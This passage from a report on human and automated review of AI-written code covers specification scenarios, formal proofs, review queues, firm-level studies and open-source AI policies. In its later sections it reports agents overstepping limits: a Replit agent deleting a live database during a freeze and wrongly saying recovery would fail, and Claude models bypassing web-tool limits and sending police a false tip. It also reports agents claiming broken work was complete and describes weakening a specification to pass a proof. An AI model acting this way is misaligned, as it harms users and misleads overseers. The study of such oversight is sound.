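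| How to validate a ship's identity number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Under the medical rule, a hospital may not enter a code for how an injury happened, such as a fall, as the patient's main diagnosis. The rule is in published guidelines, but no reviewer in the panel found the violation in any of its five attempts.

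The fuel result is in a way more worrying. The code had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule in all five reviews and approved the code, which would have made a person reading the review more confident in code that contained a dangerous mistake. Gemini caught the mistake every time, so a reviewer from another company did help here.

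The perfect score for the scenarios means much less than it seems to. Zietsman acknowledges writing them with knowledge of where the bugs were. Real specifications have gaps, and a scenario about fuel reserves would have been useless if its author had believed the same wrong figures. The sample is tiny, and two of the four reviewers in the panel run on Anthropic models. Small accidents also affected the results. Gemini at first read the specification files from the disk, so Zietsman repeated its reviews without access to them. Amazon Q's score on the gas rule fell from five to two when Zietsman removed an unused line that had served as a hint.

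Having a rule is also different from having it in executable form. The scenarios contained the rules, while the AI reviewers had to know them already, so a fairer test of the format would give the reviewers each rule in plain English. Something similar happened by mistake in the second experiment. The code comments at first described the conventions, so Claude could check the code against them, and Zietsman had to remove the comments and start again. A company that can't turn its rules into scenarios would therefore probably still gain from writing them down where an AI reviewer can read them. The reviewer's verdicts would be less dependable than a scenario's, since models given prose requirements sometimes reject correct code.

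The invoice rule resembles the medical one, except that a model is very unlikely to have been trained on it if the company never published it. Zietsman thinks such private rules are the most important case and that no public experiment can test them, because the experiment would make the rule public.

### What people still have to check in a specification

Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a model drafted scenarios from written feature requests in under five minutes, and staff said this often saved a full working day per feature.

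Checking such drafts can go wrong in the same way as a code review. If the request for invoice downloads doesn't mention ownership, the model may draft tidy scenarios about PDF files and button labels, and a manager may approve them all. Reading for omissions is still hard, but a page of scenarios gives the manager a better chance than a thousand lines of code. Each scenario also puts a business question in front of somebody who can answer it:

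```
Given an employee of customer A without access to billing
When the employee requests customer A's invoice
Then the server ...
```

Neither a programmer reading the diff nor a model can complete the last line with any authority, so the manager may have to ask the customer.

Scenarios are still examples. "When customer B requests it, then the server refuses" tests one customer and one invoice. Passing that test does not establish how the server will respond to customer C or to an invoice number with a stray space in it.

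### What a proof guarantees

A proof can cover every possible input. The programmer or an agent writes the specification in a formal language, then writes a proof that the code satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it or how many earlier attempts failed. This suits AI well because a model can produce a convincing but wrong argument, and the checker will reject it.

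The guarantee covers the exact statement and nothing else. Sorting a list of numbers is the classic example. Here is a formal specification of it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, with only one condition on the result:

```dafny
method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
```

The condition requires the output to be in ascending order, meaning that no number is larger than one that comes after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this condition for every input, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The verifier is therefore correct to accept the program.

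The specification also has to require that the result contains the same items as the input:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(items)
```

A multiset records how many times each item occurs. If the condition only required the same distinct values, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an item. With both conditions, any list of numbers has exactly one correct output.

Even this sets no time limit, so a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one would pass, although 20 different numbers have more than two billion billion orderings. It also allows two invoices from the same day to come out in either order when the program sorts by date. If a website shows ten invoices per page and sorts them again for each page, one of the two could appear twice and the other never.

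A formal version of the invoice rule might require the server to send an invoice only to the customer who owns it. The faulty download code violates this rule, so the checker would reject it even if its naming were tidy. But a server that refuses every request satisfies the rule, so the specification must also require the server to send an invoice when its owner asks for it.

A reader must also check what the proof assumes. This one might assume that the login code has identified the customer correctly and that the database lists the right owner. Proof languages usually let an author assume a statement without proving it, and tools can list these assumptions. An agent that can edit the specification could get a proof accepted by weakening a condition, much as it might rewrite a test. People should control the specification and read every change to it, even if they never read the proof.

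### What proofs cost

Before AI, proofs of this kind were far too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving about 8,700 lines of C correct had taken around 20 person-years, including work on tools, or about two lines per person per working day.

Most of that labour went into writing proofs, and AI systems now produce very large machine-checked proofs, particularly in mathematics. When an AI system writes the proof, the main human task is to check that the statement being proved matches what people want and that its definitions mean what they appear to mean. This is easier for mathematicians because the statement of a famous theorem is often short and many experts already agree on it. A company's billing rules are harder to check because they have exceptions and change when the sales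 department makes a new offer.

Whether proof is worth using probably depends on how long the specification is. For a sorting routine, two lines of specification can replace reading a long and clever program. A short specification can also replace reading the code for some security rules, such as the one about who may download an invoice. But a complete formal description of the whole page could be as long as the code and harder for the manager to read.

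A sensible compromise is to prove that the code follows the few rules whose violation would do the most harm, and to test the rest. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, an online-banking case study, takes a similar approach.

A proof of the two invoice conditions would let a reviewer stop looking for the missing ownership check. It wouldn't rule out code that also writes a copy of each invoice to a log the whole company can open. Someone would have to anticipate that leak and add a third condition, or find it by reading the diff.

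## What happens in companies when review cannot keep up

Finding a leak by reading the diff requires someone who knows the invoice code, and a company has only a few people who do. When agents send them more changes than they can read, the changes wait, the reviewers hurry, or the company lets some changes through unread. All three have happened, in proportions that vary widely between companies.

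### Why delays grow faster than the work

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day. When 8 arrive on an average day, the average change takes half a day to get through review. When 9.5 arrive, it takes two days. The work has grown by 19% and the delay has quadrupled. The formula is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where *T* is the average time in days from submission to the end of the review, *μ* is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a day, and *λ* is the number that arrive. The delay depends on spare capacity, which in this example shrinks from 2 changes a day to half a change. At 10 arrivals a day there is none left and the queue grows without limit. At 11 it grows by about one change a day, so after a working year the team is some five weeks behind.

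The formula assumes that changes arrive at random moments, that most are quick to read and a few take very long, and that the team reviews them in order, as a single reviewer would. It also assumes that the average rates of arrival and review stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. If changes arrived at even intervals and all took equally long, none would have to wait as long as the team could keep up. Waits on real teams can also be longer than the formula predicts, because only certain people may be allowed to approve a change.

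Real queues don't grow forever, because reviewers skim, authors hold changes back, or a manager drops the rule that somebody must read everything. The formula leaves out these reactions, as well as changes that come back for another review. If reviewers return a share *p* of changes after each reading, and the authors resubmit them, the reviewers face *λ*/(1 − *p*) readings a day. With 8 new changes a day and one in ten returned, the average change spends a full day in review instead of half a day. With one in five returned, the reviewers face 10 readings a day and the queue never settles.

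### More code, longer waits and a little more finished work

The largest study of this in companies is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They use data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data covers work from the first saved code to the finished feature. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison is valid if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

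The paper changed a good deal during 2026. In the August version, which covered 718 firms with data up to March, firms that adopted agents wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Finished work, measured by the number of tasks that teams closed in the tracking program Jira once the code was in use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The economists also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had become bigger.

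The version of 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sets out its results:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait until a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time from that start to approval | +58.5% |
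| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Jira tasks finished | +13.7% |

The last figure is only borderline significant, but it lies above the range in the August version. The newer version adds five months of data, during which firms may have got better at using agents, or the agents may have improved. The set of firms also changed, so the difference between the two versions doesn't establish a trend. Claims that the paper shows no gain in finished work rely on the August version. In the newer one, roughly a third of the extra code showed up as extra finished work.

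Woodruff, who writes about software design, attributes the gap between code and finished work to reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back. That surely explains some of the gap, but it can also arise without reviewers catching anything, when a team writes code it never needed or uses more lines for the same feature. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is consistent with careful review but also with several other explanations.

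Hiring more reviewers might not shorten the queue much. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and that knowledge takes time to build and is very unevenly spread. One junior engineer told the economists about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and got to the junior's work about once a week. Nearly any volume of work would produce long waits there.

### Too many changes, or worse drafts?

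Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reaches a different conclusion from the August version. Requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed about the same size. This suggests that the drafts got worse, since higher volume alone would make each change wait longer but not need more correction.

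The economists' abstract gives this reading some support, since it reports that a larger share of changes needed revision and includes lower draft quality in its model. The November figures also support it. Dividing the growth in lines by the growth in pull requests gives only about 6% more code in each. According to Woodruff, the economists also estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review, more than the 35.7% growth in pull requests. In the simple queue, a team whose capacity grew faster than its workload would get through changes sooner. These firms took half as long again, so each change probably went through the queue more times or needed more attention each time.

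That evidence isn't conclusive. Reviewers may ask for more because they trust agents less, as many told Rahman and colleagues they do, rather than because the code is worse. Some firms also tightened their rules. One interviewed engineer said that after AI-written changes caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens review however good the code is.

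The right remedy depends on which reading is correct. A team with too many good changes needs more reviewing capacity, human or AI. A team with poor drafts would do better to make the agent run the tests, check its work against the specification and fix what it can before review. In the queue example, if the share of returned changes falls from one in five to one in ten, the queue stops growing without limit and the wait settles at one day, with no added reviewers.

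### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that instead moved towards lighter review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase, a cautious figure based on comparing developers only with colleagues in the same months. They expect the company to be near the upper end of what AI can do, because it did not limit AI use and was keen on the tools.

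The company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Percentages hide how much code this let past human eyes. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company later had 310, divided roughly like this:

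| What people did | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which makes it less likely that reviewers read everything as closely as before, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

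In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers on average commented more on each change. Woodruff had written that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading their paper. An average over 655 firms can easily include some like this company, and Woodruff adds that firms that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most. The target may also explain part of the difference, because a reviewer at this company who sent a change back held back the number that management had promised to double.

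Agents may not be the main reason that reviewers write less. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in comparison projects without agent activity. The developers who worked with agents tested slightly more and wrote 76.8% longer pull request descriptions. In the AI research projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the gap in human review between AI and other pull requests disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. Reviewers everywhere may be short of time, or may be letting automated tools make the minor comments.

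### What a revert rate can and cannot show

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that cancel an earlier one) fell slightly. Together with the bug-fix figures described earlier, this is decent evidence that quality did not collapse. If one in ten changes had begun to break the product, the company would have seen it in these figures.

The number of failures can rise even when the share of changes that fail is stable. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate that developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, which undo earlier changes. Reverts per pull request fell, but users still encountered more changes bad enough to be undone. For people who rely on the product, the total number of failures matters more than the number per pull request.

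Growth in output also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. A revert counts in the month it is made, which may be long after the faulty change was merged. Suppose output grows by 10% a month and faults take three months to surface. This month's reverts then undo changes from three months ago, when there were about 25% fewer pull requests, so the measured rate is about 25% too low. If growth stopped, the measured rate would rise to its true level.

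Developers often fix a fault with a new change or switch the feature off, and neither counts as a revert. The researchers also warn that the AI label may be applied mostly to safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

The most serious faults barely affect a company's revert rate. Suppose a company reverts 20 of every 1,000 changes, and one in 1,000 exposes private data. If agents doubled the number of leaks and the company caught and reverted every one, the revert rate would rise from 2% to 2.1%, which nobody would notice amid ordinary monthly variation. Undiscovered leaks wouldn't change the rate at all.

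To find out how many faults its checks miss, a company could pick a random sample of merged changes each month, including those that no person read, and pay somebody to search them thoroughly for faults. It could also record every serious fault that reached users, the change that caused it, and the checks that change had passed.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied records of when and how more than 100,000 GitHub developers used AI. They compared developers who took up a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. The total rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. At later stages of development, MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

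For agents that work alongside the programmer, IT Brew reports a 741% increase in lines of code, a 65% increase in pull requests and a 20% increase in releases. The increase shrinks by far the most between lines of code and pull requests, before any reviewer is involved, so review can't be the main cause. Either the pull requests became about five times as long, which would burden reviewers heavily, or much of the code never went into one. Many people on GitHub work alone and have nobody to review their code.

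Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in general, which must include deciding what to build and getting it ready for users as well as reviewing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can take the place of the other, and at zero the two would be useful only in a fixed proportion. A standard formula with that elasticity, giving the two kinds of effort equal weight for the sake of illustration, is

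$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Q* is output, *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, all starting at 1. If AI effort rises by 180%, to 2.8, and people do no more than before, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited AI effort would bring it to 1.26. If people also got through twice as much, output would reach 2.27. Other weights would move the ceiling on what AI can add alone, but there would still be one.

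Even released software may go unused. App stores received moderately more new apps, yet total usage didn't increase. A company that removed review would release more features, but its customers might not have time to try them.

### Making review faster, or making it look faster

Pressure to speed up review will grow. Woodruff describes a simulation in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, in which software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These five-year projections deserve little trust as forecasts because the field changes every few months, but an executive who sees them will want faster review.

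Smaller changes, better tests and clearer explanations shorten the wait for approval by making changes faster to understand. Approving more changes automatically, or setting a target for the time to merge, also shortens the wait. A company can't distinguish these two approaches by approval times alone. It would have to count the faults that get through review, which few companies do.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer, so it profits if readers conclude that review is in trouble. Of those who answered, 22% said their organizations track defects that reach production, 30% said they track how many AI tokens they use, and 24% said they track nothing about code review.

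Among respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviews had slowed down since their organizations adopted AI, according to 38%, while 25% said they had sped up. These answers point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's data, which doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The sources disagree about the size of changes. Pull requests had grown according to 67% of respondents, and the company with the doubling target also found that they had grown, but the Harvard data shows hardly any growth.

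Another 47% said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The figure doesn't show whether a person also reviews that code, but often one does, since 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. In the same survey, however, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who mostly checks that code runs and passes its tests would approve the faulty invoice download, and one who understands the intent but not every detail might too, because the intent is clear.

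AI reviewers don't seem to have eased people's review workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and found no evidence that those who used AI for review, or often saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed, had less difficulty with the volume. The tools may still help, because the interviews suggest that teams adopt them when they are already swamped. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

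CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer has shipped risky changes without asking for a review, it sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer. This at least bases the amount of checking on past defects. But someone still has to judge which changes are low-risk, and 68% of the survey's respondents said their reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

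### What AI laboratories report about their own work

Companies that build AI models still report a lot of human involvement in coding, even though they have the newest tools, staff who know them well and strong reasons to automate. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, and the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. The 88% doesn't measure how often people review code, because a person who tells an agent to try a different approach counts as involved but may never open the diff.

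OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A laboratory that hands over both kinds of work therefore needs people for different reasons. In serving code, agents need help with three tasks out of four, so somebody has to be available to take over. In monitoring, agents succeed 79% of the time, and a person who has watched one succeed four times in a row will find it hard to stay alert for the fifth. These success rates don't measure how easy the failures are to notice. If a failed task stops with an error message, people need to check only the failures. If it ends with a report that everything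 is fine, they have to check the successes as well, and a 79% success rate leaves them as much to check as a 25% one.

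## Approving what agents do and answering for the result

An agent's final report can also leave out things it did while working. Suppose the agent that builds the invoice download needs invoices to test with. It might create fake ones on the programmer's machine, or it might find a password in a settings file, connect to the live database and delete real records to get a clean test. The diff wouldn't show which it had done.

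A diff also doesn't show who will deal with the consequences. Even if one agent wrote the change and another approved it, a person still has to phone the customers if the change causes problems.

### Careful readers of code, casual approvers of actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before a risky step, such as running a command or opening a file outside the project. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking how they approve such steps and how they review code. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, the researchers recruited current users of coding agents through social media (mainly LinkedIn), referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. A valid response earned up to $6.

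The researchers removed 380 of the 583 submissions. They excluded 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks, duplicate answers and respondents identifying themselves as bots. They excluded another 251 that took under 13 minutes, and seven after a closer look, including one containing an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". All 251 fast responses came from the social media group, so the cut-off could have distorted the results, but the main findings pointed in the same direction in both groups. The sample isn't representative of developers in general, and nearly two-thirds of the people in it live in the United States.

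About half of the developers surveyed (105 of 202) said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Of these, 61% said they often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because one type of action out of seven was enough to count, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is sensible. The rates for individual types were lower. Of all respondents, 36% often let agents use the internet or outside services without close review, and 21% often let them read passwords or other sensitive files that way, which is harder to excuse.

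Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, were also less careful than others about six of the seven types of action.

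Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to private data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve, though some people may simply be more careful both in inspecting diffs and in approving actions.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents also said that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write, and half admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

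### Why permission prompts wear out

To answer a permission prompt, someone has to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of other work. Nearly all of these commands are harmless. If a programmer gets 100 prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one comes up about once every two working weeks. By then, the programmer has correctly approved about 1,000 others and clicks "yes" out of habit. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

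Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. People reject plans for many reasons, including a change of mind, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance, but they suggest that people engage with a question when it comes up rarely and concerns something they care about.

Of Claude Code's users, 62% have either switched the approval prompts off at some point or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work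 steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That works for slow mistakes, such as pursuing the wrong approach, but an agent can finish a deletion before anyone can stop it.

Anthropic also tested how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its own automatic check, which lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. The published totals give this breakdown:

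| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers did worse as they saw more prompts, blocking about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would therefore help, but the testers missed most of the commands even early in a session.

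A tired human is also a weak backup. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the automatic check the default for most of its individual and team plans. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people protecting their own company's database might check more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But a model graded the sessions, and people who choose different settings probably do different work.

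The automatic check did less well on an earlier test with more realistic cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which Claude attempted something beyond what an employee wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't obviously permit the agent to overwrite its history. Only the user knows what the request was meant to cover, and Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

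### A deleted database and a false police tip

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells an online programming service. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, and it later said it had "panicked". That statement isn't good evidence of the cause, because the model generated it after the deletion.

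The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

The most useful human check would have been to confirm, before the agent started, that it could not change the live database. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, and the agent could act against it. No code review could have prevented the data loss. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between the development and live databases, a better way to undo changes, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The human check that did help was Lemkin's attempt to restore the data, even though the agent had told him it would fail.

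Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a different sort of incident. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

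Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and then described a sighting. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Asking a person to approve every web request would probably have failed here, because a form submission looks much like any other request and a test can involve thousands of them. Somebody could instead have decided in advance which live sites, if any, the models might reach. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since done this by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The link-shortening cases show that somebody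 also has to test such limits, because the fetching tool already had some and Claude got around them. A person who read the logs in July could have told the police two months sooner.

### Limits, visibility and the ability to undo

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned getting the work right, but 59% included at least one of three other requests: seeing what the agent does and why (35%), limiting what it can reach (34%), or being able to undo its mistakes (19%). One respondent wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action".

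Limiting what an agent can access replaces hundreds of small decisions with one larger decision before the work starts. A programmer who gives an agent a copy of the invoice database with fake customers doesn't have to judge each command that touches an invoice. The programmer still has to make sure that no file the agent can read contains the password to the real database.

Visibility is the easiest of the three to add, yet only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what agents do. A log can't prevent a deletion, but it lets people find out what happened without relying on the agent's account. That matters because 41% of respondents said they often saw agents claim that work was complete when parts were missing or broken.

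Undoing an agent's action helps more in some cases than in others. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A team can usually restore a deleted branch from somebody's copy. It can cancel a token, but it may never know whether anyone used it first. If an agent sends a tip to the police, the team can't take it back. People's attention is therefore best reserved for the few actions that can't be reversed, and they are more likely to read an approval prompt that appears only for those.

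At present, how much freedom agents get depends heavily on the developer. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in that freedom, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't make up for it with more safeguards. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions may go ahead automatically, which need approval and who checks the effects.

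### Who answers when something breaks

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool, Cursor, and the model it was running, Claude Opus, among others. Many people online blamed Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worry about ending up in a similar position, responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

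Some open-source projects have adopted written policies on AI-assisted contributions because they take code from strangers. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

The Linux kernel has one of the clearest rules. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding that line. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, sign, and take full responsibility. An assistant that looks for bugs must try to demonstrate each non-trivial one and let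 a person send the reports, because maintainers have been losing too much time to unverified reports.

The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, where Sasha Levin offered to write the rules down but didn't promise to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Its first version also required an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reduced this to the word "LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. The September copy of the Linux kernel documentation still included the tag, but it was gone by November, although developers on the Linux kernel mailing list had pointed to a separate document on generated content that covers disclosure. The developers did not change the rule about human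 responsibility during those months.

The LLVM project, which maintains a widely used set of tools for building compilers, asks for more evidence that contributors understand the code they submit. They must read and review everything a model wrote before asking others to look at it, and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. It also bans using AI tools on the easy problems set aside for newcomers, which are meant to help them learn. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the policy after a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025. The policy is mainly meant to protect maintainers' time, and it calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more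 of their time than it is worth.

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, went further in June 2025 by adopting a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. It uses the same kind of sign-off as the kernel, whose developers let a person take on the copyright risk of submitting a model's output by signing. QEMU's maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly certify the right to submit that output while its copyright status was unsettled.

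Neither kind of rule is easy to enforce, because a maintainer can't see whether the contributor read the code or whether a model wrote it. LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions comes closest to a test, but a contributor can have a model answer them.

### Payment cards and European law

Rules for companies are often vaguer about whether a person must read the code. Businesses that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard written by an industry council. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, requires a review of custom software for vulnerabilities before release, but the review may be manual, automated or both, so a company can meet this requirement without anyone reading the code. If a company chooses manual review, the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result.

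The standard separately requires "authorized parties" to approve changes to live systems, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if a change fails. In effect, its requirement for approval is firmer than its requirement that someone read the code. It also doesn't specify who the "author" is when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, the person who prompted it could count as the independent reviewer, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

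The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts its duties on the manufacturer. A company that sells software in the EU must assess the risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test and review its security regularly. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting starts on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't require a human to read code. It covers products and the remote services they depend on, but generally not websites offered purely as a service, so the invoice page might fall outside it.

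The EU's new product liability directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer if a defective product injures them, damages their property, or destroys or corrupts data that isn't used for professional purposes. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A record showing that an engineer read every line, or the lack of one, wouldn't in itself settle whether the manufacturer is liable. Companies can't claim under the directive, so business customers whose invoices leaked would have to rely on their contracts or on other laws, such as those on data protection.

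Of these rules, only the open-source ones clearly require a person to review AI-written code, and they make no exception for people who are busy. PCI DSS requires a review but allows software to do it. The two European laws hold a company responsible for the result and let it decide how much of the code people should read. Liability still affects that decision because it increases the loss a missed fault can cause, but only if someone discovers the fault and traces it to the product.

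### Checks that nobody signs for

Companies already let compilers, test suites and vulnerability scanners pass or reject changes without a named person signing off on each result. It is fair to ask why an AI reviewer's results need that sign-off.

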